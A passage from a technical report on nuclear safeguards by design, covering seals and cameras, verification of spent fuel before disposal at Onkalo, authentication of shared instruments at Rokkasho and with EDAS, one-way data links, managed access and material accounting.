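If everything agrees, the original measurement still stands. If that measurement was wrong, however, an intact seal only preserves the mistake.

Inspectors need to be able to reach the seals. The SMR Regulators' Forum wants designers of new fuel containers to consider how easily inspectors can get to them and attach seals. *Safeguards by Design*, a white paper by the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators (STUK and FANC), reports that late attention to safeguards at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland left seals in hard-to-reach places.

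### Measuring fuel before burial at Onkalo

The hardest case is a final repository, because its builders intend nobody to reach the fuel again. Finland's Onkalo repository is about 430 metres deep in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported on 22 October that the government had granted an operating licence, 22 years after construction began. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the waste company Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium there, in about 3,300 canisters, and expects disposal to continue into the 2120s.

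Posiva has not yet buried any spent fuel and has not said when it will start. STUK must carry out an inspection before burial can begin. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that in August the company drilled the first hole for a fuel canister, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide.

STUK has told the countries that supplied Finland's uranium that all verification must take place before disposal, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland notifies fuel suppliers of final disposal plans*. Until now, inspectors have checked much of this fuel by counting it and looking for Cerenkov light. Honkamaa, Moring and colleagues (2021) set out a stricter plan on behalf of STUK, the European Commission and the IAEA in *Safeguards Verification Concept for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. They argue for measuring every assembly with the most sensitive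 methods available, because nobody knows what later generations will want to know about the fuel.

*Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa et al., 2025) describes the two instruments, which sit one above the other in the storage pool. The first works like an X-ray scan, except that the radiation comes from the fuel itself. Two banks of 91 detectors circle the assembly and record gamma rays, from which a computer reconstructs a cross-section. Individual missing or dummy rods are visible in the image. Rods in the middle are the hardest to see because the surrounding uranium absorbs much of their radiation.

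The second instrument counts neutrons twice. For the first count, N₁, water and plastic slow down neutrons that escape from the assembly and reflect some back into it, where they split more atoms. For the second, N₂, a cadmium shield absorbs most of these slow neutrons before they can return. The instrument's result is the ratio R = N₁/N₂. An assembly that could not multiply neutrons would give about 0.97, while most of the spent fuel measured so far gives between 1.03 and 1.05. Rimppi (2025) says in a slide presentation that it is easy to tell whether fissile material is present but harder to work out how much. Anyone passing off a fake assembly would have to imitate both the gamma image and the neutron ratio.

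Each measurement takes about five minutes and adds about ten minutes, including handling, to the loading of an assembly. The transfer cask carries 36 assemblies, enough for three canisters, so the checks add about six hours per load. Honkamaa and colleagues want more than 99 percent of measurements to succeed. At 97 percent, about one assembly in each load would fail its first measurement. If failures are independent, the chance of a whole load passing at the first attempt is about 70 percent with a 99 percent success rate (0.99³⁶), compared with 33 percent with a 97 percent rate.

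Honkamaa and colleagues chose to measure the fuel in the pool, so cameras and seals have to cover its journey to the encapsulation plant. Inspectors would not need to watch that journey if they measured the fuel at the plant, just before it goes into its canister. But the plant has nowhere to put a doubtful assembly, so an unclear result could stop the whole line, and Honkamaa and colleagues do not want inspectors to be under pressure to reach a convenient answer.

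At the plant, machines move the fuel into a canister with an iron insert and a copper shell 5 centimetres thick, and weld the lid shut. Lam Redondo's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* describes a laser system that could record the weld's profile as a unique signature. A changed profile would show that someone had opened the canister.

### Keeping cables and boreholes out of the rock

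An inspector might want to leave a sensor beside each buried canister. The sensor would need power and a way to send data, probably through a cable. A cable running through the backfill and tunnel plugs could give water a path. A borehole from the surface would be worse. Nagra, the organization responsible for disposal in Switzerland, explains that a repository's safety relies on the tightness of the rock, and advises against drilling nearby. The Swiss nuclear safety regulator, ENSI (2020), requires repositories to be designed to stay safe after closure without further measures.

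Safeguards do not end at closure, however. The IAEA considers that people could dig the fuel out of any mined repository, whether or not its designers planned for retrieval, so the agency has to monitor the site indefinitely. Closure and continued monitoring are compatible as long as inspectors monitor from outside and the repository's safety does not depend on their equipment. Lam Redondo suggests seismic monitoring, which could detect tunnelling into the rock. At Onkalo, analysts would need an accurate account of when and where Posiva is excavating to distinguish its work from such tunnelling.

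Outside monitoring can show that nobody has dug down to a canister, but not what the canister contains. Future inspectors will have only the measurements made in the pool and the record of the fuel's journey from there to confirm the contents. The Finnish licence requires Posiva to preserve the essential data and make them available to the state, which takes over responsibility for the fuel after closure.

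### When a seal or camera fails

A forklift can hit a seal, or its wire can corrode, so a broken seal does not prove diversion. Inspectors first look for another record that covers the same period, such as camera images or a second seal. If one exists and shows nothing unusual, they can replace the seal and continue.

Inspectors prefer two systems that fail for different reasons. Suppose a store has 100 casks and each cask's seal has a 1 percent chance of failing between annual visits. On average, inspectors will find one failed seal a year. If a camera also has a 1 percent chance of missing the relevant period, independently of the seal, both records will fail for the same cask about once in a hundred years. But a power cut may stop every camera at once, so seals that need no power complement cameras better than more cameras on the same circuit would.

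If no record covers the gap, someone has to measure the fuel again. The difficulty depends on how far the fuel has moved towards burial. The table shows the stages an assembly passes through on its way to Onkalo.

| Where the record is lost | What inspectors can still do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Storage pool | Repeat both measurements under water | A short delay |
| Journey to the encapsulation plant | Measure the fuel in the plant before welding | The line may have to wait |
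| Welded canister above ground | Have the canister cut open and measure the fuel | The canister is lost |
| Repository | Rely on surviving records, or ask for the canister back | No direct check unless the canister comes up |

The backup in the encapsulation plant works in air, which makes it somewhat weaker. In 2021, nobody had shown that the gamma scanner worked well in air, but Rimppi and colleagues report that later studies were successful. The neutron instrument relies on water to reflect neutrons, so the plant would have to adapt it or use an older detector that checks the fuel's history but not how well it multiplies neutrons.

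Honkamaa and colleagues would open a welded canister only in "a very serious and exceptional case". Once the canister is underground, inspectors could ask for its return, but the operator would have to dig through backfill and handle a heavy, radioactive object to answer a question that may have a harmless answer. Relying on the remaining records would be less disruptive but would leave a permanent doubt. Keeping a second, independent record of the last few hundred metres of the canister's journey would take little effort by comparison.

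Sealed reactors have a similar problem. The Generation IV International Forum notes that an interruption in remote monitoring may require a special inspection of a microreactor's inventory. With the vessel closed, inspectors could examine its welds and seals, measure the radiation outside and compare the declared power history with other evidence. To count the fuel, they would have to open the vessel, and a remote site may not have the equipment to do that safely.

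An accident can both destroy safeguards records and block inspectors' access. Ordinary safeguards became impossible at Chernobyl's Unit 4 and at the four damaged units of Fukushima Daiichi. Specialists had to combine earlier records with an analysis of the accident to work out what had happened to the fuel. The SMR Regulators' Forum wants safeguards systems to keep working during abnormal events where possible. In practice, this means protecting cameras and data storage against power cuts, heat and water, and keeping a copy of the records elsewhere.

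### When inspection equipment endangers the plant

Inspectors' equipment can itself be a hazard. In an example from the SMR Regulators' Forum, an IAEA cabinet topples during an earthquake. Even if the cabinet is unimportant to the reactor, it has to stay upright because it could fall on equipment next to it.

An engineer can bolt a cabinet of safeguards equipment to the floor strongly enough to survive the design earthquake, or put it where it can't hit anything important if it falls or slides. A cabinet 2 metres tall needs more than 2 metres of clear floor in every direction it could fall, and more if it might slide. Small reactor buildings have little spare floor, so the designer should reserve the space, anchor points and power supply before other equipment fills the room. STUK and FANC recommend physically separating safeguards equipment from other plant systems.

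A camera inside the reactor containment may need a cable through the wall, and every such penetration is a possible leak path in an accident, when the air inside is hot and under pressure. The penetration needs a fitting that can withstand those conditions, and the operator has to test it for leaks. Including a spare penetration in the original design costs little, but drilling a new hole in a finished containment is a major safety modification. The camera could instead store its pictures inside until the next outage, but then inspectors might learn of a problem a year late. Several instruments could also share a cable to reduce the number of holes, provided that the inspectorate can trust the data.

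Inspectors also receive a radiation dose. Suppose that 40 seals are in an area with a dose rate of 0.5 millisieverts per hour, and that each takes 12 minutes to check. Checking them all would take eight hours and give an inspector 4 millisieverts, a fifth of the average annual limit of 20 that many countries apply to radiation workers. Moving the seals behind a shielding wall, or using seals that inspectors can read from a distance, would avoid most of this dose. The SMR Regulators' Forum asks designers to keep dose rates low wherever inspectors or plant staff need to go.

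The SMR Regulators' Forum expects designers to provide other means of verification for areas that are too dangerous to enter while the reactor is running or are closed for security reasons. A camera behind a shielded window might be enough, or a detector on the only route by which fuel can leave. Either can replace an inspector's visit only if it covers every way out. A detector at the main hatch is of little use if a fuel container also fits through the maintenance opening. For a temporary hazard, such as a contaminated room awaiting cleaning, the operator should contact the IAEA or the national regulator instead of installing permanent equipment.

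### Managed access

The Additional Protocol, which many states have concluded in addition to their comprehensive safeguards agreement, gives inspectors access to more places, including buildings where the state has declared no nuclear material. They can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and attach seals. This "complementary access" helps them find undeclared activities, but it may also take them past guard posts and close to commercial secrets and hazardous equipment.

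Article 7 allows the state to request managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to protect commercially sensitive information, or to meet safety and physical protection requirements. The state can also tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need it.

Suppose inspectors want to check that a workshop beside a reactor is not being used to separate plutonium. The operator covers a proprietary machine, switches off the guards' monitors and leads the inspectors along a route that avoids the alarm station. They wear dosimeters and protective clothing, and leave after 20 minutes because of the dose rate. If they can't look under the cover, they might take swipe samples from the machine and the floor around it, or measure the radiation through the cover. Traces of plutonium would show up without revealing how the machine works.

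Under the article, these arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to provide credible assurance that there are no undeclared materials or activities at the location. The operator may therefore restrict what inspectors see, but they must still be able to check for undeclared materials or activities. The operator and inspectors can still disagree about how much access is enough, especially on safety, where the operator knows the hazards better. An operator with something to hide could exaggerate the danger. Inspectors can guard against this by measuring the dose rate themselves and proposing another inspection method, such as a camera on a pole.

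Sanders and colleagues rate Article 7 as conflicting with both safety and security, although its purpose is to make such conflicts manageable. Their rating is fair in one respect, because the article leaves the compromise to be worked out by the people present at the visit. The article also covers only visits under the Additional Protocol. For routine inspections of declared material, the state and the IAEA agree on access points and procedures beforehand, so a designer who has made one of those points inaccessible can't rely on managed access under Article 7 to solve the problem.

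## Shared instruments versus independent verification data

Inspectors who cannot reach nuclear material have to rely on instruments, and the plant often already has suitable ones. Operators need to know the volume of liquid in a tank, the weight of a container and whether radiation levels are changing, and inspectors need much of the same information. If they share a sensor, the plant needs only one installation and one hole in the shielding, and fewer people enter radiation areas to maintain it.

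Comprehensive safeguards agreements also favour sharing instruments, because they require the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Tolk and Zendel (2009) cite these provisions in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* and call sharing the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals in increasingly automated plants.

Safeguards must allow for the possibility that the operator is cheating, so a normal reading is weak evidence if the operator owns the sensor, calibrates it and controls its cable. Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories, and Zendel, of the IAEA, write that people often ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's data, and that without adequate protection the only valid answer is "I don't know".

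### From the detector to the inspector

A neutron detector might stand beside a route along which an operator moves containers of plutonium powder. Neutrons from a passing container produce electrical pulses in the detector. A cable carries the pulses to electronics that count them, and a computer stores the counts. An inspector later compares the counts with the movements the operator declared, but a dishonest operator could interfere at every stage.

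| Stage | What a dishonest operator could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Add shielding or an extra radiation source | Cameras, random independent samples |
| Detector | Replace it or change its settings | Sealed enclosure, checks with a known source |
| Cable to the electronics | Feed in artificial pulses | Short cable in protected conduit |
| Electronics | Alter the software or the clock | Sealed enclosure, inspectors' control of updates |
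| Data link | Delete, replace or replay messages | Digital signatures and time stamps |
| Storage and review | Change the files or the analysis software | Checks on the inspectors' own computer |

Tolk and Zendel assume an opponent with the resources of a state who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, so keeping the design secret offers little protection. The opponent can practise on a copy of the equipment and manufacture exact replacements for enclosures damaged in a break-in. He may also pick up stray electromagnetic signals that reveal when a measurement is under way.

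A unit next to the sensor uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for each message, and the inspectorate checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails. A time stamp inside the signed message prevents the operator from passing off old data as current. The unit has to sign the data before the operator can reach them, because a signature added at the far end of an exposed cable would also validate data altered in the cable.

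Everything before the point where the data are signed needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, a box or conduit that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Inspectors have to examine its surfaces regularly, sometimes from scaffolding and always with an escort. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant whose builders ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics without such conduit. Workers later had to install several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes because they could pull the cable through only a limited length at a time. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work. Signed data can travel over ordinary cables, and in at least one case they pass through the host country's network and computers.

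If someone puts a sheet of lead in front of the detector, the data are authentic but wrong, and neither signatures nor enclosures can reveal the problem. Inspectors therefore calibrate instruments themselves or watch the operator do it, use sealed reference sources, and take samples at short notice.

Suppose an operator must falsify 30 transfers to divert a given amount of material, and inspectors sample one transfer in ten at random. If a sample always exposes a false reading, the chance that inspectors miss all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the operator needs to falsify only five transfers, the chance rises to 59 percent. Random checks therefore work best where other measures limit how much anyone can take at once.

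### The price of joint use

The IAEA's policy paper on joint-use equipment took effect in 2006. As Tolk and Zendel described the rules in 2009, the agency's head of safeguards must approve each arrangement, and experts must analyse how someone could defeat the equipment in the way the partners will use it. The equipment is then sealed, and the operator cannot open it without the IAEA present. The IAEA must also approve and install any software update. If the equipment fails at night or on a weekend, the operator may have to wait for the IAEA before opening it.

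Operators may also have to wait for the data, because the IAEA wants their declaration first. Every measurement contains some error, which a dishonest operator could exploit after seeing the result. Suppose a tank holds 50.0 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors' gauge reads 49.6. An operator who sees that reading can declare 49.6 kilograms, remove 0.4 and leave the records in agreement, while one who has to declare first can only guess the error. Tolk and colleagues advise that joint use may not be appropriate if the delay causes the operator significant problems.

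Keeping inspectors' data from the operator rules out sharing many of the instruments on which safety depends, because the operator needs to know a reactor's pressure or temperature at once. Either the plant needs separate sensors for the operator and the inspectors, or the inspectors have to accept that the operator sees their data.

These limits frustrate operators and governments, who ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that trusting them in this way would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Protected data also benefits honest operators, because an error in an unprotected record can put a legitimate plant under suspicion and leave its operator with no good way to show that the instrument was at fault.

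### Solution monitoring at Rokkasho

The IAEA's largest test of shared instruments was at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel to separate its plutonium and uranium, and Rokkasho was designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Much of the plutonium is dissolved in tanks behind heavy shielding, where nobody can count it. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems at the plant.

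The operator measures the depth of liquid in a tank by bubbling air through a tube that dips into the liquid. The deeper the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape at the bottom of the tube. The depth is h = p/(ρg), where p is the pressure difference between the bottom of the tube and the space above the liquid, ρ is the liquid's density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A second tube that ends at a different depth gives the density. Calibration converts depth into volume, and a sample shows how much plutonium each litre contains.

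The system covers more than 90 tanks and other process units. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) reports that the IAEA owns the pressure gauges on the 12 most important tanks and uses the operator's instruments on the rest. For 80 vessels, the plant splits the signal after the operator's sensor and sends a copy to the inspectors' cabinets. The IAEA's own gauges measure volume to within 0.05 percent, or 25 grams of plutonium in a tank holding 50 kilograms.

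Inspectors checked the calibration of the more important tanks more thoroughly. For the most important tanks, they followed three complete calibration runs, in which staff added known amounts of liquid and recorded the pressure. For the least important, they used the operator's figures. The IAEA can also recalibrate its gauges in place with portable equipment.

Software compares readings between tanks. If 500 litres leave one tank, about 500 litres should arrive in the next, so an operator who falsifies one reading has to falsify the other to match. Inspectors at an earlier plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, made similar comparisons by hand, using paper charts from 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson argue that coordinating false readings on so many chart recorders would have taken great effort. Digital records weaken this protection, because one program could alter all 25 records consistently. Engineers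 at Japan's older Tokai plant added tamper detection and a way for inspectors to authenticate the tank-monitoring system, according to JAEA's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency*.

Inspectors at Rokkasho also share the operator's sampling system, which blows small containers through a network of tubes at 20 metres per second. They added their own detectors along the tubes to time each container on its way to the laboratory. At that speed, a 100-metre detour would delay a container by five seconds.

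An international forum of experts recommended shared systems at Rokkasho to save money and space. Sharing proved difficult and expensive because most of the installed systems had few or no authentication features, and engineers had to add them afterwards. Authentication was so expensive for one instrument, which measured waste drums, that the inspectors gave up plans to share it. Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommend separate systems for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever possible, and suspect that IAEA-owned equipment might have been cheaper overall.

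Much of the expense at Rokkasho came from adding protection late, which weakens it as evidence against sharing instruments. Ehinger and Johnson think that early consultation and testing would have avoided that expense. They also expect a lack of space to force some sharing in any plant. At Rokkasho, for example, the operator and both inspectorates share a network of 142 neutron detectors mounted on the sealed boxes in which machines handle plutonium powder.

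### When detectors fail together

Even the IAEA's 12 gauges at Rokkasho depend on the operator's air tubes. During tests before the plant handled spent fuel, engineers found that protective sleeves around the tubes in the main input tank trapped air and caused false pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost. Extra gauges on the same tubes would not have helped, since they would also have given false readings.

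If two detectors each miss 10 percent of the events they should record, and they fail independently, both will miss the same event 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If a fifth of each detector's failures instead have a shared cause, such as a power cut or trapped air, both will miss 2 percent of events for that reason. Each detector's remaining failures, on 8 percent of events, are independent and coincide 0.64 percent of the time (0.08 × 0.08), so both detectors will miss about 2.6 percent of events in total.

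| Events that every detector misses | One detector | Two detectors | Three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A fifth of failures shared | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Operator falsifies the common data line | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When detectors of the same kind can fail from a shared cause, adding a third hardly helps, because the total probability of failure can't fall below 2 percent. Adding a detector that fails for different reasons would help more, just as seals and cameras work well together because they fail for different reasons.

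The last row applies when an operator decides to cheat and controls a cable or computer that carries all the data. The operator can then hide every event, no matter how many detectors there are. One detector outside the operator's control is therefore more useful than ten within it, even if that one detector misses 10 percent of events.

The operator must not know when a shared detector is out of order. If it is down at random 10 percent of the time, he runs a 90 percent risk of detection whenever he moves material. If he can see its status, he can wait for the next failure. Tolk and Zendel warn about this for shared equipment, and also want the IAEA to disguise the signals by which one sensor switches on another. Otherwise an operator could learn by trial and error how slowly to move to avoid triggering a camera.

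### Copying a signal without disturbing it

Inspectors can also tap the operator's signal instead of sharing the whole instrument. Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is a small box that fits into the cable between a sensor and the operator's computer. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes the design. The operator's wires run straight through the box, so the sensor and the computer stay connected even if the box loses power. A separate circuit copies the signal and passes it across an electrical isolation barrier to a small processor, which timestamps, signs and encrypts the data and sends them to the inspectors' computer.

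*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) describes a nine-month trial with the European inspectorate, Euratom, at the Springfields fuel factory in the United Kingdom. Two of the EDAS boxes copied data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale at the portal through which cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. They copied 698 scans and 663 weighings without an error, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. The operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

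The trial tested reliability well, but it did not aim to test whether the system could resist an operator who was trying to cheat. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists several weaknesses that such an operator could have exploited. The clock reset whenever the power failed, the secret keys had no tamper-indicating enclosure, and the box could not detect whether someone had unplugged the operator's cable. By running the cable around the box, the operator could have weighed a cylinder while the inspectors' computer showed a working box and an idle scale.

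A later version detects a disconnected cable and erases its secret key within about 50 microseconds if someone breaks in. Its clock is accurate to five parts per million, or about two minutes over nine months. The parts cost about $370 per box in a batch of ten, which is small compared with the cost of several hundred metres of conduit.

Copying a signal has two limits that better hardware cannot remove. If someone puts the wrong label on a cylinder, the box signs the wrong number. The operator also sees every reading the inspectors see, so the inspectors cannot insist on a declaration before the operator knows their measurement. Thomas and colleagues therefore present EDAS as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments, useful for working out what happened when something looks wrong.

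A faulty connection to a safety channel could be dangerous, whereas a faulty scanner at Springfields would have been a nuisance. Suppose a reactor has three pressure sensors and shuts down if any two read above a limit. A short circuit in the branch that carries one sensor's signal to an inspector might lower the voltage on that sensor's line, making the sensor appear to read low. The other two sensors can still trigger a shutdown. But if all three lines have the same type of branch, the same defect could disable them together.

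EDAS's isolation barrier addresses this problem with components that pass signals in only one direction, so the box can't send anything into the operator's line. Thomas and colleagues report that the operator's signal would remain readable even if the receiver in the box short-circuited. This is encouraging, but a regulator would want much more evidence, including how the box behaves in heat, radiation and an earthquake, before allowing it on a line that can shut down a reactor. The present version works with only one type of digital connection.

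Seals are a further difficulty because technicians must be able to test or replace a failed safety sensor at any hour, without waiting for an inspector to open a seal. A designer can instead take the inspectors' copy of the signal from beyond the safety channel's isolation device, so that a fault in their equipment cannot reach the safety channel. The operator still controls the signal up to that point, so inspectors should treat the copy as supporting evidence. If an important conclusion depends on the reading, they need their own sensor and cable. According to its guidance for designers of reprocessing plants, the IAEA may ask for a separate signal cable even for joint-use equipment, so the designer should leave room for one.

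### Two sets of cameras

The IAEA installs its own cameras at nuclear plants, in sealed enclosures with backup batteries, although sending inspectors the pictures from the plants' many security cameras would cost little. Guards who work for the operator or the state can turn, switch off or replace a security camera, so its recordings cannot prove that the operator has not moved or tampered with the fuel.

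Protecting security cameras well enough for safeguards would make them worse for security. Guards need live pictures and immediate repairs, but a camera under IAEA seal might stay broken until an inspector arrived. Guards also want to move the camera to follow an intruder, while an inspector wants a fixed view of the fuel. As in the fuel hall, security planners would also rather keep their pictures on site.

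The SMR Regulators' Forum asks that security and safeguards surveillance systems not interfere with each other. Designers therefore need to check sight lines, lighting and power for both systems together. A new security camera may block an IAEA camera's view, and switching off the security cameras for maintenance should not cut power to the IAEA cameras.

Inspectors can still use the operator's pictures as supporting evidence. At Rokkasho, they can use the operator's unauthenticated cameras to help read the identification numbers on spent fuel. Someone has to explain any mismatch between those pictures and the inspectors' own records. If the two agree, inspectors gain some confidence, but less than they would from a second protected camera.

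Safety and security staff have more reason to share alarms, since both work for the plant. *Exploring Operational Safeguards, Safety, and Security by Design* (Schanfein and Mladineo, 2015) points out that attackers may know how to disable the cameras but probably do not know about the radiation monitors that warn of an accidental chain reaction. If these monitors also report to the guards' alarm station, they could show where the attackers are taking the material. The paper also proposes that accounting staff who notice a possible loss tell the guards, who can then check the doors before an insider gets the material out of the building.

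### Counting pebbles and measuring salt

Instruments in a pebble-bed reactor count the fuel pebbles and measure their burnup, which is how much of their fuel the reactor has used. Safety, security and safeguards staff need different things from these instruments. The operator uses the burnup reading to decide whether a pebble goes back into the core or to a canister for spent pebbles.

Williams, Cipiti and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces*, compare what a missing fuel pebble would mean to security planners and to safeguards inspectors. For a security planner, the loss of one spent pebble is serious because someone might use it in a device that spreads radioactive material. Safeguards inspectors look for a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Williams and colleagues suppose that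 2,000 pebbles contain a significant quantity and that a canister holds that many. A single pebble is then 0.05 percent of a significant quantity, and inspectors could keep accounts by the canister.

The figure of 2,000 is hypothetical, and the real one is probably much higher. A typical pebble starts with about 7 grams of uranium, and only a small part of that turns into plutonium, so 2,000 pebbles contain far less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Renda and colleagues conclude that theft of bomb material is not a significant concern at such a reactor. The worry about a single pebble is separate because it is about radioactivity.

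The core of the reactor that Renda and colleagues studied is 2.4 metres wide and 8.93 metres high. If pebbles 6 centimetres across fill 60 percent of that space, the core holds about 210,000 of them. A counter with a 0.1 percent error would be off by about 210 pebbles. That error may not matter to an inspector looking for tens of thousands of missing pebbles, but it makes the count useless to a guard looking for a single one. A radiation alarm on every exit from the fuel-handling area would help guards more than a more accurate count.

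Counting canisters is not quite enough for inspectors either. Plutonium is better suited to weapons if the fuel has spent only a short time in the reactor, so a government might want to remove pebbles early and record them as fully used. To detect this, inspectors need to check the burnup measurement, at least for a random selection of pebbles, before the operator fills and closes the canister. Branching the signal from the operator's instrument would give them every reading, and a reference pebble of known burnup, kept under seal, would help them check whether those readings were accurate.

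A molten salt reactor has no fuel items to count, so inspectors have to estimate the amount of salt and multiply it by the concentration in a sample. According to the IAEA, the uncertainty of such measurements at reprocessing plants is typically 1 to 2 percent. If the salt contained 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, 1 percent would be 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. Williams and colleagues cite preliminary research on molten salt reactors in which the overall measurement error was also larger than the amount inspectors need to detect.

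Taking more samples reduces only random errors. Four samples would cut a random error from 10 kilograms to 5. But if some fuel has plated out on the pipes, no sample of the liquid will include it. The SMR Regulators' Forum expects operators to track this material during normal operation, maintenance and accidents, and inspectors to verify the results. It also expects designers to plan for verification when the operator drains the salt from the reactor, and to prevent the operator's and inspectors' instruments from interfering with each other.

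Inspectors therefore have to monitor the exits as well as measure the total amount of plutonium. The loss of eight kilograms is hard to detect in a store of 1,000 kilograms, but the same amount should be much easier to detect in a container leaving through a monitored hatch. Williams and colleagues expect molten salt reactors to rely more on seals, cameras and other monitoring for this reason. They also suggest using the instruments that keep the reactor running safely to account for its plutonium. That would give inspectors more data, but the readings would need the same protection as other data from the operator.

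### Getting data out of the plant

If instruments can send their data to the inspectorate, inspectors learn of a fault within minutes instead of at the next visit, and they need fewer visits. But cybersecurity specialists want as few outside connections as possible. Renda and colleagues note that designers may isolate the most critical control systems from all other networks. The SMR Regulators' Forum accepts remote transmission for safeguards as long as it does not compromise cybersecurity.

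The inspectors' instruments can have their own network, with no connection to the systems that run the plant. Ehinger and Johnson recommend this for the computers that collect safeguards data. An attacker who broke into that network from outside might then corrupt or steal inspection data, but could not reach a pump or valve. Shared sensors make the separation harder because the two networks come close together at each one.

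A one-way link, often called a data diode, gives further protection. In a typical design, the plant side has only a light source and the outside has only a receiver, so data can leave through an optical fibre but nobody can send a command back. The link does not protect against false data entered inside the plant, and encryption is still necessary to keep outsiders from reading what leaves.

The receiver also cannot request a lost message again. The sender can number the messages and send each one several times, but a long interruption still leaves a gap, so the plant has to keep a copy for inspectors to collect. The EDAS prototype could not use a one-way link between its box and the inspectors' computer, because the two have to exchange messages to set up an encryption key. The link would have to come after that computer.

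Sending less data reduces the risk of exposing sensitive information. If 70 cameras each sent a one-megabyte picture every five minutes, about 20 gigabytes would leave the plant every day, and the pictures would reveal a good deal about its layout and routines. If each camera instead sent a 100-byte status message every minute, the total would be about 10 megabytes a day. Inspectors could receive the status messages immediately and the pictures a day later, when they are less useful to someone planning an attack. The delay would matter little at a plant like Rokkasho, where the planned inventory checks are about ten days apart.

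Remote maintenance is harder to reconcile with cybersecurity. Tolk and colleagues suggest an encrypted two-way connection through which the IAEA could repair and update its equipment without a visit. A one-way link doesn't allow remote updates, so an inspector has to bring each one to the plant, where security staff will want to check it for malicious software. The check must not let them alter the update. They could, for example, test a copy while the inspector keeps the signed original.

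## Design features that serve more than one purpose, and their limits

Walls are easier to share among safety, security and safeguards than instruments are, because walls do not need to be authenticated. A thick reactor building contains accidents, slows attackers and limits the ways someone could secretly remove fuel. The SMR Regulators' Forum finds significant synergies between the three disciplines in such structures. Duplicate cooling equipment, nuclear material accounting and passive cooling can also serve more than one discipline, but each stops doing so under certain conditions.

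### What a thick wall does not stop

Kim and Kang (2012), in *Where Nuclear Safety and Security Meet*, warned that terrorists could cause an accident like Fukushima's by disabling a plant's safety systems. They recommended that new plants have containment buildings able to survive a terrorist attack by plane, and that operators make emergency power more secure. New plants need both because a containment building does not cool the fuel, so an attacker who cuts off power and water may not have to break through the wall.

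A wall designed for accidents may be too weak for an attack. The IAEA's *Identification and categorization of sabotage targets, and identification of vital areas* (2024) lets analysts set aside an attack if the plant's design already covers its effects, such as blast, heat or vibration, but they have to check the actual load on each structure. A wall that withstands a fuel tanker exploding 200 metres away may not withstand a much smaller charge placed against it, so a barrier that keeps vehicles at a distance can protect the wall better than extra concrete. Designers can also place office buildings to block an attacker's view of the reactor, which costs little if planned before construction.

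*Toward a New Approach for Vital Area Identification for Cutting-Edge Nuclear Facilities* (Williams, Clark and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving designers credit for bullet-resistant building materials. It argues that if a shell of these materials surrounds the whole reactor building, the rooms inside become less urgent to protect. This is reasonable for attackers who have to break in, but the most important rooms still need their own locks because a worker with a valid access card can walk through the shell.

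Thick walls help inspectors only if cameras or seals cover the openings. The reactor vessel can also serve both safety and safeguards in a severe accident. If the molten fuel stays inside the vessel, less radioactivity escapes and inspectors know where the material is, even if they can no longer count it. The SMR Regulators' Forum expects the vessel to hold molten fuel more often in small water-cooled reactors because their fuel gives off less heat. The vessel will not hold the fuel if it loses heat too slowly to keep its steel from melting.

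### One set of accounts for thieves and governments

Kovacic and colleagues identify material accounting as the main area where security and safeguards have overlapped so far, since the same records can reveal theft by an insider or diversion by the state. The SMR Regulators' Forum wants accounting systems to deal with both theft in a single event and theft of small amounts over a long time. The second kind is much harder to notice. Suppose that a fuel factory's monthly accounts have a typical error of 100 grams and an insider takes 50 grams a month, so that no single month looks unusual. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the running total grows with the square root of the number of months, reaching 600 grams after 36 months (100 × √36). By then the insider has taken 1,800 grams. An alarm set at three times the typical error would go off at that point, three years after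 the first theft. If the errors come from a badly calibrated scale, they do not cancel out, and the theft may take even longer to show.

Accounting therefore can't replace checks at the exits. It also fails for both security and safeguards if the person who keeps the books falsifies them. A recount by a second employee can protect the operator against a dishonest bookkeeper, but it doesn't protect an inspector if the operator is dishonest. Accounts also give no warning of sabotage, since a saboteur doesn't have to remove any material.

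### From fault trees to rooms

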